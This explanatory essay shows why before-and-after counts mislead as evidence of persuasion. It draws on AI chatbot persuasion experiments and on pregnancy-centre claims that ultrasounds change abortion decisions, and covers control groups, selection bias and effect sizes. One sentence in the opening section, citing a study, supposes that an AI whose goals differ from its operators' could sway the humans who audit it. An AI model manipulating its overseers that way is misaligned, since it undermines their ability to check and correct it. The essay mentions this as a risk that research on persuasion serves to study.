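# Why before-and-after counts mislead as evidence of AI persuasion, and how to measure it properly

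## What does a before-and-after count leave out?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, intend or do, usually through a written conversation with a chatbot. Researchers study it much as they study canvassing or advertising, by asking people for their views before and after a persuasion attempt. Claims about persuasive power often rest on the simplest summary of these answers, a count of the people whose views changed. Without a comparison group, such a count is called a before-and-after tally. It shows that people changed their views, but not whether the persuasion attempt caused the change.

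The difference matters because people have reason to act on the numbers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compare AI systems with expert human persuaders and describe how a highly persuasive AI could affect public life. Elections could go to the campaign with the best system, scams and disinformation could need fewer people, and an AI whose objectives differ from its operators' could sway the humans who audit it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a more dramatic scenario in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it. Some AI developers publish persuasion tests with their new models, and the results can influence release decisions. Yet Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI's persuasive ability is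 substantially less well understood than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

The effects of persuasion can also be small. In an experiment described in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, supporters of Kamala Harris who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Ordinary drift between two ratings could hide a shift of that size or be mistaken for one.

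### Two claims of the same form

The first claim is about abortion, not AI. Since 2004, Focus on the Family, a Christian organisation that opposes abortion, has given grants to pregnancy centres in the United States to help them buy ultrasound machines and train staff to use them. *Proof that Indiana’s Ultrasound Law is an Effective Way to Save Unborn Lives*, an article on its news site, the *Daily Citizen*, reports that 861 women in Indiana received counselling and chose to have an ultrasound at these centres, and that 839 of them, or 97 percent, "made a choice for life". The article concludes that 97 percent of women at risk for abortion changed their minds after viewing the scan. Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal organisation, cited the same figure to the US Supreme Court in a dispute over Indiana's ultrasound law. Truth or Fiction's *Do 78 Percent of Women Considering Abortion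 ‘Choose Life’ After Seeing an Ultrasound?* examines a national version of the same kind of claim.

The second claim is about a single person. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. They illustrate the procedure with one participant's conversation, after which that participant's belief fell substantially. Journalists make similar claims about themselves. In *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*, Caddy (2026) reports that the chatbot almost succeeded.

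A tally of 861 women has the same structure as a story about one believer. Each gives views from before and after an encounter with a persuader, which can lead readers to credit the persuader with the whole change.

### The missing comparison

A before-and-after count leaves out the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have believed or done without the persuasion attempt. The treatment effect is the difference between what happened with the attempt and that counterfactual. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same moment. Once a woman has seen the scan, we can't observe what she would have believed or done without seeing it.

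A little notation shows where the tally goes wrong. Let B be the view before the chat, A the view after it, and C the view the person would have held at that later moment with no chat. Then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

The left side is the before-and-after change. The first term on the right is the treatment effect, and the second is drift, the change that would have happened anyway. A before-and-after count measures their sum, so treating it as the effect assumes that drift is zero.

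Suppose 100 people oppose a policy, talk with a chatbot, and 40 of them end up in favour. Another 100 comparable people also oppose it but don't talk with the chatbot, and 30 of them end up in favour. This second group is the control group, and its count of 30 gives an estimate of C. The chat accounts for 10 of the 40 changes in the first group, and drift accounts for the other 30. The 40 alone isn't enough to work out the chat's effect. If only 5 people in the control group had changed sides, the estimated effect would have been 35, and if 45 had, that would have meant the chat made people less likely to change sides.

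The Indiana claim leaves out what share of those 861 women would have continued their pregnancies after the same counselling without a scan. The scan added about 2 continued pregnancies per hundred women if that share was 95 percent, or 47 if it was 50 percent. The *Daily Citizen* article doesn't give the share, so its tally is compatible with the scans having a large effect or none.

The subtraction also gives only a net effect, so even a perfect experiment would not show which of the 40 people changed their minds because of the chatbot. An effect of 10 in a hundred could mean that the chat won over 10 people and put off nobody. It could also mean that the chat won over 25 who would otherwise have stayed opposed and put off 15 who would otherwise have come round, which gives the same 40 against 30.

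A single striking conversation is even weaker evidence, because somebody usually picked it for being striking. Costello and colleagues put their conversations online, and Nieman Lab noted that visitors can filter them by how much each person's belief changed, so anyone can find the most dramatic case in a few clicks. Such a case can show what a persuasive chat looks like, which is how Costello and colleagues use theirs. They base their estimate on a comparison of groups. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), the psychologists Campbell and Stanley criticized case studies for comparing one closely described event with a vague memory of how such things normally go, and a single conversation used as a measurement has the same defect.

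### What else could have moved people

Campbell and Stanley gave the before-and-after tally its technical name, the one-group pretest-posttest design, and drew it as a measurement, a treatment and a second measurement in a row. They introduced it as a "bad example", though they thought it better than a single measurement and worth doing where nothing better is possible. Much of their treatment of this and neighbouring designs is a catalogue of rival explanations for a change:

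- Outside events can do the work, as in 1940, when France fell while students in a classroom study were reading Nazi propaganda, and the news was a likelier cause of their changed attitudes than the reading.
- People change with the mere passage of time, and according to the textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research*, Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller found that depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15 percent on average before any treatment.
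- Being asked can itself prompt a change, in the way that the first weigh-in of a diet study may start people losing weight.
- The measurement may change between the two occasions, for instance when graders relax their standards from one batch of essays to the next.
- Selection misleads when the people who sought out the treatment already differed from everyone else.
- Dropout misleads when the people whom the persuasion annoyed leave before the second question, so that those who remain look more persuaded than the group that began.
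- Regression to the mean brings people chosen for an extreme first score closer to the average on the second, with no intervention at all.

Outside events, the passage of time, repeated asking, changes in measurement and regression to the mean all contribute to the drift term, C − B. Selection and dropout instead affect who is counted.

How much these rival explanations matter depends on the case. Campbell and Stanley observed that outside events become a more plausible explanation the longer the gap between measurements, and are close to trivial in an experiment that finishes within an hour or two. This helps AI studies that measure beliefs just before and after a short conversation. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the conversation took minutes, and people rated the same statement before and after it. Everyone included had started above the midpoint of the belief scale.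 Afterwards, 27.4 percent of those who had argued with the AI about their conspiracy theory had fallen below the midpoint, against 2.4 percent of a control group who had talked with it about something neutral. The effect was the difference between the groups, 25.0 percentage points, so a before-and-after count would have overstated it only slightly, but researchers needed the control group to know that. A decision about a pregnancy unfolds over days or weeks, so partners, relatives, money worries and second thoughts have much more room to change it.

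### Why chance should choose the control group

A comparison group helps only if its members resemble the people who received the persuasion. In an example from Campbell and Stanley, a school invites poor readers to voluntary remedial lessons and 30 percent of them come. Even if the invited and uninvited pupils started out equivalent, the 30 percent are probably the ones most troubled by their scores and most eager to improve, and nobody can identify their exact counterparts among the uninvited. Comparing them with all the uninvited pupils would credit the lessons with the effects of that motivation. Campbell and Stanley recommend comparing everyone invited, including those who didn't come, with everyone not invited. This keeps the groups alike, but it understates how much the lessons help pupils who attend. Researchers now call the result an intention-to-treat effect. The Indiana women resemble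 the 30 percent, since all of them chose to have the scan.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who talks with the persuasive chatbot, the result is unrelated to anyone's age, mood, stubbornness or private doubts, or to traits that no researcher thought to measure. On average, the two groups contain the same mix of people, so the change in the control group is a fair estimate of how the others would have changed without the persuasive chatbot. Both groups live through the same news, grow equally tired and answer the same questions twice. If the researchers recruited people for their extreme views, both groups drift back towards the average by about the same amount. Campbell and Stanley insisted that matching people on background characteristics is no substitute for random assignment, because matching equalises only the traits that somebody measured.

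A comparison that holds only on average needs many people. With 100 in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of several people, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 10 in the example above runs from about −3 to 23, so the chat may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between about 6 and 14 per 100. This is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues needed 18,978 conversations to compare AI with several kinds of human persuader.

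In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale. Software then randomly assigned each participant, on arrival, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rated the policy again. The neutral chat is an active control, a similar experience without the persuasion. Campbell and Stanley had already pointed out that no experiment compares a treatment with nothing, because the control group spends the time on something. If the control participants had just waited, the estimate would have mixed the effect of the arguments with any effect of typing to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

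Random assignment doesn't stop people from dropping out of a study. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5 and 5.0 percent of matched participants before the final measurement, and in two of the four experiments the loss differed between conditions. When they recalculated the comparison between AI and humans under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, the AI still led. A before-and-after count doesn't allow this check because it has no second group to compare losses with.

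### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Even in a sound experiment, the same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 30 to 40 percent is a rise of 10 percentage points, and also a rise of a third. Researchers also call one unit on a 0–100 rating scale a percentage point. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

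Costello and colleagues' first experiment supplies all of these. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that argued with the AI than in the control group. The share of people below the midpoint was 25.0 percentage points higher in the AI group. The before-and-after drop in belief was 21.4 percent of the starting level in the AI group, compared with 1.0 percent in the control group. The effect was 1.15 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. Effects in standard deviations need some care when compared across studies, because the same shift in points looks bigger in a sample with less spread.

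Counts of people who cross a line can differ even more from average shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of the people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans. In the same two experiments, the AI's average effect over everyone was 13.9 points relative to the neutral chat. Both figures are correct, but the 48 percent is a count of conversions, or moves from one side of a dividing line to the other, and it includes opponents who would have crossed without any persuasion. It also depends on where people started. If the line is at 50, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a conversion, even though the much larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

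## How was the claim that 78 percent of women change their minds after an ultrasound produced?

A national version of the Indiana figure is that 78 percent of women considering abortion decide against it after seeing an ultrasound. It comes from a press release by the National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA), *National Survey of Prolife Pregnancy Centers Shows Major Influence of Ultrasound* (2015). NIFLA is a legal network for pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. At the time, 1,050 of its members worked as medical clinics and offered ultrasound. NIFLA asked them how many scans they had given in 2013 to women at risk of abortion, and what percentage of those women had decided against it. Only 410 centres answered. They reported 75,318 scans of women they had identified as "abortion-minded" or "abortion-vulnerable", and said that 58,634 of these women "chose to carry to term".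 Dividing 58,634 by 75,318 gives 78 percent.

The centres answered on the women's behalf, and NIFLA published no figure for women who came to the same centres but had no scan. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group that opposes abortion, gives slightly different numbers in *Lives Saved Impact at U.S. Pregnancy Help Centers*, citing NIFLA's newsletter. It reports 406 centres, 74,009 scans and 57,599 women. The percentage is the same, but these women "indicated that they were going to carry", so the figure measures intentions rather than births.

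Campaigners soon used the number to claim that ultrasounds cause women to change their minds. Thomas Glessner, NIFLA's president, announced that the survey "conclusively" showed that a mother considering abortion will more than likely choose life if she sees an ultrasound. The conservative Family Research Council (2015) made much the same claim. That July Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin and a candidate for president, said that if people can see the unborn child, the odds are "pretty high they're going to keep the baby". In *Walker*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Kertscher (2015) rated the remark Mostly False and pointed out that NIFLA had not said whether anyone checked that the women gave birth. The campaign group March for Life repeated the 78 percent in 2019, and Truth or Fiction rated it Not True after finding no peer-reviewed study that supported it. Both verdicts concern the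 effect of scans on women's decisions, and the 78 percent may still be an accurate record of what 410 centres reported.

ICU Mobile, an anti-abortion organisation based in Ohio that scans women in mobile units, produced a similar but smaller tally. In 2010 it gave ultrasounds to 1,389 women, classed 613 of them as "abortion minded or abortion vulnerable", and counted 533 of those 613, or 86.9 percent, as having "made a decision for life". Kertscher (2013), in *More than 90% of women change their minds about having an abortion*, traced how others used this figure. Rachel Campos-Duffy, a conservative commentator, had said that "upwards of 90 percent" of parents seeking an abortion decide against it once they see an ultrasound. Her source was the website of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic group, which said "up to 90 percent". The Knights had relied on ICU Mobile and on Focus on the Family,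 which told Kertscher that it claimed no particular percentage for women seeking an abortion. A result for 613 women had therefore been generalised to women as a whole, first as at most 90 percent and then as at least 90 percent. The Knights removed the statement from their website after Kertscher's enquiry.

### Who gets into the count

Selection bias arises when the people counted differ systematically from the people a claim is about, or from the people in the comparison. March for Life's claim was about women considering abortion. NIFLA's count included a woman only if she visited a pregnancy centre, had a scan there and received one of the two labels, and if the centre answered the survey. Someone at the centre also had to judge whether she had chosen abortion.

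Many women who visit pregnancy centres already want to have the baby. *Pregnancy outcomes after exposure to crisis pregnancy centers among an abortion-seeking sample* (Cartwright, Tumlinson and Upadhyay, 2021) describes earlier interviews with prenatal patients in Louisiana. Of the patients who had been to a centre, over three-quarters were already planning to continue the pregnancy when they went, and wanted a pregnancy test, emotional support or baby supplies. These interviews miss visitors who went on to have abortions, so the share among all visitors must be lower. Still, a centre can't count every visitor who later gives birth as a conversion, which is why the labels matter so much.

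A count of scanned women also excludes those who leave after counselling or decline an ultrasound. Other women come because they want a scan. In Christianity Today's *Saved by sonogram*, a counsellor at a New York centre estimated that about 20 percent of visitors wanted a sonogram because they were worried about the health of the fetus. Some of these women were presumably hoping for good news and would have continued the pregnancy if they got it.

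Centre staff assign the labels, using checklists that the Charlotte Lozier Institute describes. The criteria for "abortion-minded" include asking how to get an abortion, having booked one, or having begun one. Those for "abortion-vulnerable" include being undecided, not having ruled abortion out, and lacking support from the important people in one's life. A third label, "likely to carry", is for a woman who has said she will continue, whose pregnancy appears healthy, and who has the support of all the significant influences in her life. A woman who wants the baby but whose boyfriend objects doesn't fit that description, and if staff record her as abortion-vulnerable, her decision to continue counts as a success. The institute presents the checklists as a way to reduce bias, and they may well make staff more consistent, but the staff who fill them in work for the organisation whose success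 the labels help to measure.

The figure also leaves out the 640 centres that didn't answer NIFLA. Centres with good records, or with results they were proud of, may have been more willing to reply. If the missing centres had each done as many scans as the others, and 60 percent of the women they scanned had continued their pregnancies, the combined figure would have been 67 percent. A large sample doesn't prevent this kind of error, even if the survey was, as Glessner called it, the largest national sampling on the question.

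The outcome counted is usually the intention a woman last stated to the centre. The Charlotte Lozier Institute acknowledges that centres don't record every client's birth, and that a client's last appointment or contact can be the ultrasound appointment. Jim Daly, writing as president of Focus on the Family in his 2007 blog post *Lifesaver*, also explicitly reported intentions. He wrote that 88 percent of at-risk clients leave centres that offer counselling and ultrasound "with intentions to carry their babies to term". A woman who says this as she leaves may later have an abortion or miscarry and remain in the count.

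The main study by Cartwright and colleagues shows how much can happen after a visit. It recruited people across the United States as they searched online for abortion services. Of the 857 in the final sample, 112 had visited a confirmed pregnancy centre by the time of a second survey four weeks later. By then, 29.5 percent of these visitors had had an abortion and another 43.8 percent were still trying to get one, which leaves about 27 percent who planned to continue the pregnancy. Among people who hadn't visited a centre, 50.5 percent had had an abortion. The researchers lost touch with 31 percent of the original participants, and visitors may have differed from non-visitors beforehand, so the 21-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the centres' effect. But a count taken at the end of the visit could have recorded some of the people still seeking an abortion as having decided to continue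 the pregnancy.

### Decided and undecided women in one number

These tallies all depend on self-classified intent, a starting intention known only from the person's own statement or from a label given by the organisation that reports the result. Nobody can check it later. It also captures intent at only one moment, and according to *Welcomed Pregnancies*, women's feelings about unplanned pregnancies may change rapidly and significantly over time. Where staff draw the line between labels also affects the percentage, even if no woman's decision changes.

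Merging the labels makes this worse. Take an invented group of 100 women "at risk for abortion", of whom 70 are undecided and 30 have decided to have one. Suppose that with no scan, 90 percent of the undecided women would continue their pregnancies, and so would 50 percent of the others, because a partner came round or they had second thoughts. Now scan all 100, and suppose that the scan has no effect on anybody. Then

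70 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.50 = 63 + 15 = 78.

The centre can truthfully report that 78 percent of at-risk women chose life after an ultrasound. But 63 of the 78 had no decision to reverse, and the other 15 would have reversed theirs anyway. The percentage depends as much on the mix of undecided and decided women as on the choices they make. If the scan still had no effect, the figure would be 86 percent with 90 undecided women and 10 decided ones, and 70 percent with 50 of each.

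As with the Indiana tally, the same 78 could also reflect a large effect. If only 70 percent of the undecided women and 20 percent of the decided ones would have continued their pregnancies without the scan, 55 would be expected to continue anyway, and the scan added 23.

Real figures also vary with how the women are labelled, as in the example. The Christian Post reported that 84 percent of clients considering abortion in Focus on the Family's ultrasound programme decided to continue, which is close to Daly's 88 percent. For abortion-minded women alone, Focus on the Family has given a figure of 54 percent. Kertscher found a similar drop at ICU Mobile. The Charlotte Lozier Institute gives both kinds of figure for Care Net, a network of over 1,200 pregnancy centres, using 2020 data on women who viewed their scans.

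| Organisation | Broad group "at risk" or considering abortion | Abortion-minded or already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the Family | 84 to 88% | 54% |
| ICU Mobile | 86.9% | just over half |
| Care Net | 75% | 42% |

In Care Net's figures, 42 percent of abortion-minded women continued their pregnancies. Even if every abortion-vulnerable woman also continued, the overall rate could reach 75 percent only if no more than about 43 percent of the group were abortion-minded. So more than half of the women behind the 75 percent were only "vulnerable". NIFLA didn't publish its figures by label, so nobody can say how many of its 58,634 women had ever intended to have an abortion.

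### Did more women continue once centres had machines?

Defenders of the 78 percent figure have a better argument than the survey itself. They say that centres existed before they could afford ultrasound, and that their success rates rose once they had it. *National Right to Life News* repeats a dramatic version, in which 20 to 30 percent of abortion-minded women continued their pregnancies before the centres had ultrasound and 80 to 90 percent did afterwards. It attributes these figures to a pregnancy centre survey that appeared in the *Washington Times*, but doesn't give the number of women or centres.

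*Bonding with Baby*, a 2002 magazine article by Stricherz, gives a more detailed version of the claim. It describes an unpublished study by Eric Keroack, the medical director of A Woman's Concern, a pregnancy centre in Boston. Keroack compared women from two 18-month periods who had told staff that they were considering abortion. Between July 1998 and the end of 1999, the centre had no ultrasound machine, and 58 percent of the 366 women he tracked had abortions. Between October 2000 and April 2002 it had one, and 24 percent of 434 women had abortions. Births rose from 33 to 63 percent. This is much better evidence than NIFLA's, because the earlier clients give a rough idea of what would have happened without the scan, and Keroack counted abortions and births instead of intentions.

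Keroack himself said the study's weak point was that he couldn't follow the 35 percent of clients who didn't respond. If that share was missing in each period, the true abortion rate was between 38 and 73 percent before the machine and between 16 and 51 percent after it. The two ranges overlap, so the missing women could in principle account for the whole drop. For that to happen, their abortion rate would have to be about 63 percentage points higher in the later period than in the earlier one, whereas among the women he tracked it was 34 points lower. That seems unlikely, but a milder pattern of the same kind would still shrink the difference. Heartbeat International's *Dr. Keroack's Research on Abortion and Ultrasound* also reports an odd result, that women who were considering abortion had a higher birth rate (63.5 percent) than women who intended to carry (55 percent). One reason may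 be that women who intended to carry tended to have a scan when something already seemed wrong with the pregnancy. Whatever the reason, the women in the data were not representative of clients as a whole.

A centre that buys an ultrasound machine usually makes other changes too. When a centre in Bowie, Maryland, raised the money for ultrasound, it also hired a nurse manager and recruited a physician as medical director, according to Christianity Today. Visits rose by nearly half over three years, to about 550 women a year, but only 100 of them had a scan in 2002. People who run centres don't give the machine all the credit. Chris Slattery, the president of the New York centre mentioned earlier, said there would always be a need for good counsellors. Michele Chadwick, ICU Mobile's director, and an academic researcher whom Kertscher interviewed both said that counselling and other services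 often contribute to the decision.

The mix of clients changes as well. *Window to the womb*, an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, gives figures for a Dallas centre where the share of clients seriously considering abortion had fallen to 13 percent by 1998. That year the centre added medical services, which allowed it to advertise in the Yellow Pages under "Clinics, Medical", and the share later reached 24 percent. About two-thirds of the women who responded to the new listing were at risk of abortion. If the centre saw 1,000 clients before the change and 1,000 after, and half of the at-risk women continued their pregnancies in both periods, the number of "saved" pregnancies would rise from 65 to 120 although the centre had become no more persuasive. Glessner told Stricherz that ultrasound had doubled the number of women coming in and greatly increased the number of abortion-minded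 women who changed their minds, but that second number can rise even if the proportion who change their minds stays the same.

Keroack reported rates, so this objection doesn't apply to him, but rates can also change when different women visit. An increase in women looking for an abortion clinic in the Yellow Pages would lower the continuation rate, while an increase in women who wanted to see a scan might raise it. Without knowing who came to the Boston centre in each period, we can't tell in which direction its results are biased.

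Comparing women in the same period avoids some of these problems. A press report quoted in Christian Cadre's *Sonograms Saving Unborn Lives* (2006) describes a 2005 Care Net survey in which 72 percent of women "strongly leaning" towards abortion continued their pregnancies after a sonogram, against 50 percent after counselling alone. In Care Net's 2020 data, 42 percent of abortion-minded women who viewed their scan continued, against 26 percent of those who didn't. Women who agree to look may already be less sure about abortion, just as the pupils who turned up for voluntary lessons were keener to improve. Taken at face value, the comparisons give effects of 22 and 16 percentage points. Keroack's drop in abortions was 34 points. These effects are large if real, and they make it plausible that scans persuade some women, but all are far below 78.

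### Women at centres and women at clinics

Supporters of the figure also object to the evidence critics cite against it. In a 2014 study of abortion clinics in Los Angeles, nearly all the women had abortions whether or not they looked at the scan. Care Net replied that these women had already contacted a clinic, made an appointment and turned up for it, whereas women at pregnancy centres are often still exploring their options. The Guttmacher Institute supports abortion rights, but *All That's Old Is New Again*, which Gold wrote for it in 2009, similarly reported that women overwhelmingly make a final decision before they arrive at an abortion facility.

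Care Net is right that a low rate at clinics doesn't prove that the rate at pregnancy centres is false. Truth or Fiction describes a widely shared Twitter post that countered March for Life's 78 percent with a figure from the Los Angeles clinics, where 1.6 percent of women continued their pregnancies after viewing a scan. Each figure comes from one kind of place, and the gap between them mostly reflects who goes to each.

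But Walker was defending a law that required an ultrasound before an abortion, and Alliance Defending Freedom cited the Indiana tally in support of a similar law. Such laws apply to women at abortion clinics. If those women differ from pregnancy-centre clients as much as Care Net maintains, a success rate among the clients, such as the 78 percent, is poor evidence of what the laws would achieve.

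### What the groups publish now

Pregnancy-centre organisations still publish such figures, but recent ones are more often about services or a whole visit than about the scan alone. Pregnancy Help News' *Honored to serve* (2026) covers the latest annual report from Heartbeat International, the largest network. The network had 1,574 affiliated centres offering ultrasound in 2025, up from 1,493. The article doesn't give a percentage of women who changed their minds, and it gives a total of lives saved only for treatments intended to reverse the abortion pill.

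Care Net, Heartbeat International, NIFLA and Focus on the Family's ultrasound programme collaborated on the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Rising to the Occasion with Unwavering Care* (2025), a national report on pregnancy centres. Czarnecki (2026), the institute's executive director, drew on it that November in *Despite the Elections, Pregnancy Centers are Still Saving Babies From Abortion*. She cited 2,775 centres and $452 million in goods and services, and told the story of Glenda, who fell in love with her baby at the ultrasound. In the words Czarnecki quotes, Glenda describes a hard situation but never mentions considering an abortion. Care Net's medical director went further when she welcomed the report. She noted a 60 percent increase in ultrasound exams between 2017 and 2024 and described each exam as affecting three lives, including a baby "spared from death", which counts every scan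 as a rescue. Pro-Life Utah told state legislators that it had helped save 154 babies in 2025 through ultrasounds, counselling, financial help and other support combined.

Care Net's *Impact Report 2008-2024* (2025) contains the closest successor to the 78 percent claim, a headline that two out of three women considering abortion when they visit one of its centres choose life. The claim is now about the visit rather than the ultrasound, and according to a footnote it rests on the women's "last stated intent". Care Net also gives a total of 1,132,142 "lives saved" over 17 years. This total includes every at-risk woman who said she would continue her pregnancy, which assumes that all of them would otherwise have had abortions. If half would have continued anyway, the number falls to about 566,000, even assuming every woman did what she last said she would.

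## What did studies with a comparison group find about ultrasound viewing?

Slate (2014) traces the idea that seeing a scan might change a woman's mind about abortion to a 1983 editorial by two doctors. They reported that ultrasound images had hastened bonding in two patients who wanted to give birth, and speculated that the images might have the same effect on women considering abortion. Testing this requires comparing women who are considering abortion and who differ, as far as possible, only in whether they see the image. Some abortion clinics allow a fairly close comparison because they scan every patient and let her decide whether to look.

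Early studies of this kind were small. Wiebe and Adams (2009), in *Women's perceptions about seeing the ultrasound picture before an abortion*, surveyed 350 women at two urban clinics. Of these, 254 chose to see the image, and none changed her mind about the abortion. That rules out a large effect at those clinics but not a small one. If the image dissuaded one woman in a hundred, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of the 254 viewers changed her mind.

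### Fifteen thousand visits in Los Angeles

*Relationship Between Ultrasound Viewing and Proceeding to Abortion* (Gatter, Kimport and colleagues, 2014), the Los Angeles study that Care Net objected to, had a much larger sample. The researchers analysed records of 15,168 pregnancies, from 15,575 visits in 2011 to Planned Parenthood Los Angeles, an abortion provider with 19 sites. Staff scanned every patient and asked whether she wanted to see the picture, and 42.5 percent did. The study therefore compares patients who looked with patients who were scanned but didn't look, and both groups could learn from the scan how far along the pregnancy was.

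Viewers had the abortion in 98.4 percent of cases and non-viewers in 99.0 percent; 104 of 6,450 viewers and 83 of 8,718 non-viewers continued their pregnancies. The difference is 0.66 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.0. If the non-viewers show what the viewers would have done without looking, about 61 of the 104 would have continued anyway and the image persuaded the other 43, whereas a before-and-after count would have attributed all 104 to the image.

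The same result can sound much bigger when stated as odds. Gatter and colleagues also report that viewers had 1.7 times the odds of continuing their pregnancies, but the difference is small in practice because so few women in either group continued. Length of pregnancy mattered far more. The odds of continuing were almost 20 times as high for women at 17 to 19 weeks as for women at less than 9 weeks.

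According to Venkatraman's encyclopedia entry on the study, Gatter was a medical director at the provider, so this evidence, like NIFLA's, comes partly from an organisation with a stake in the subject. But the paper gives results for both viewers and non-viewers, and its definition of the outcome could overstate how many women changed their minds. Anyone who left without an abortion and didn't return counted as continuing her pregnancy, even if she had only lacked an escort home after sedation. Some of these women may have miscarried or gone to another clinic.

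### Certain and less certain women

Clinic staff also asked each woman how she felt about her decision. They classed 85.4 percent as highly certain and 7.4 percent as medium or low in certainty, and recorded nothing for the rest. Most women in the medium or low group were sad, angry, afraid or ambivalent but still clear about their decision. Only 46 women in the whole sample were undecided or didn't want an abortion.

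| Recorded certainty | Non-viewers who continued | Viewers who continued |
|---|---|---|
| High (worked out from the totals) | about 0.9% | about 1.1% |
| Medium or low | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Not recorded | 1.4% | 4.5% |

The figures in the top row, for the highly certain women, come from subtracting the other two groups from the study's totals. The paper's chart gives higher figures, 2.0 and 2.5 percent, but those would mean nearly 290 continued pregnancies in that group alone, and the whole study had 187.

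The paper also reports abortion rates of 95.2 percent for less certain viewers and 97.5 percent for highly certain viewers. Both groups saw the image, so the difference between them isn't an effect of viewing. *Ultrasound viewing in abortion care* (2014), a brief from ANSIRH, the research programme to which most of the paper's authors belonged, gives the relevant comparison. Among less certain women, 95.2 percent of viewers and 98.7 percent of non-viewers had the abortion. That gap of 3.5 points amounts to about 18 of the 527 less certain viewers.

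Gatter and colleagues conclude that viewing had no effect on highly certain women, but their odds ratio for this group was 1.37 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.93), which is as compatible with a modest association as with none. Even an odds ratio of 1.93 would add less than one continued pregnancy per hundred women. The gap between viewers and non-viewers was almost the same among women with no recorded certainty as among the 7.4 percent who were less certain.

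People on both sides of the abortion debate have used these findings. Gatter and colleagues stress that the effect was very small and argue against compulsory viewing, though they recommend offering it. Giebel (2022), writing from an anti-abortion position, describes the share of women who seem to change their minds as small but non-negligible. In the column *Abortion-seeking women want the option to view their ultrasounds*, Snyder cites the result for less certain women and argues that clinics should offer every patient the chance to look.

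### The women who looked had chosen to

These women chose whether to look, so the image may not have caused even the 0.6-point gap. A woman who half hopes for a reason to continue the pregnancy has a motive to look, and she was already more likely to continue it, whatever the screen showed. The records slightly support this explanation, since 8.2 percent of viewers had medium or low certainty about their decision, compared with 6.8 percent of non-viewers. The odds ratio was 1.70 after adjusting for recorded certainty, but a rating chosen by clinic staff can capture only some of a woman's doubts. If hesitant women were more likely to look, the gap overstates the image's effect.

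The bias could also run the other way. A woman who suspects that the image would make her doubt her decision may refuse to look, while one who has no doubts may look out of curiosity. The women who looked would then mainly be those the image was least likely to influence, and the gap would understate the effect of everyone looking.

Viewers may also differ from place to place. According to slides by Wiebe, 12 percent of women in a French study wanted to see the image, compared with 34 percent in a British one, 64 percent in South Africa and 72 percent in Canada. Women who look are probably a more unusual group at a clinic where few do than at one where most do.

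### When Wisconsin required clinics to show the image

In July 2013, Wisconsin began requiring abortion providers to place the ultrasound screen in the patient's line of sight and describe the image, though she could still close her eyes or turn her head. Because such a law changes how many women view the image for reasons unrelated to their own doubts, studying it could get around the problem in the Los Angeles data. *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law* (Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,342 charts from a Milwaukee clinic from the year before the law and the year after.

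The share of women who viewed the image or took a printout rose from 61.3 to 90.9 percent. Among women eligible for an abortion there, the share who continued their pregnancies rose from 8.7 to 11.2 percent. That 2.5-point increase is about four times the gap in Los Angeles, and chance alone would rarely produce it. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two years could have contributed.

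The waiting period can't explain the increase, because women had to wait at least 24 hours between the scan and the abortion in both years. It may help explain why so many more women continued their pregnancies in Milwaukee than in Los Angeles, since women who need a second appointment may not come back for it. *Cooling off or Burdened* (2021) estimates that waiting periods requiring two trips reduce abortion rates among a state's residents by 8.9 percent. Waiting periods requiring only one trip had no substantial effect, which suggests that the burden of the extra trip matters more than the time to think.

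Cost is harder to rule out. The share of patients who qualified for help from an abortion fund fell from 46.6 to 40.2 percent, and the clinic's director confirmed that the funds were short of money. Women who had to pay the full price had about five times the odds of continuing their pregnancies. If cost alone produced that ratio, the fall in funding would account for about 0.7 points of the 2.5-point increase. Adjusting for funding and other characteristics lowered the law's odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.23, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.50. The law also required staff to describe fetal development aloud, and women who looked away still heard the description, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the image from that of hearing the description.

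As in Los Angeles, women who didn't return counted as continuing their pregnancies. The second year had 56 more continued pregnancies than the first, but the number of women who told the clinic they had changed their minds rose only from 23 to 29. Most of the increase came from women who missed, cancelled or never booked the abortion appointment, and from charts that gave no reason. Some may have been persuaded without saying so. Others may have run out of money or gone elsewhere, although Upadhyay and colleagues note that no new abortion services opened in the period.

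### A jump or a trend?

Upadhyay and colleagues also ran an interrupted time series, a method that uses many measurements before and after a change instead of one average for each period. If the share continuing was already rising, it would probably have been higher in the second year even without the law. The method therefore fits a line to the monthly figures and checks whether it jumps or bends when the law begins:

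monthly share = a + b × month + c × law + d × months since the law

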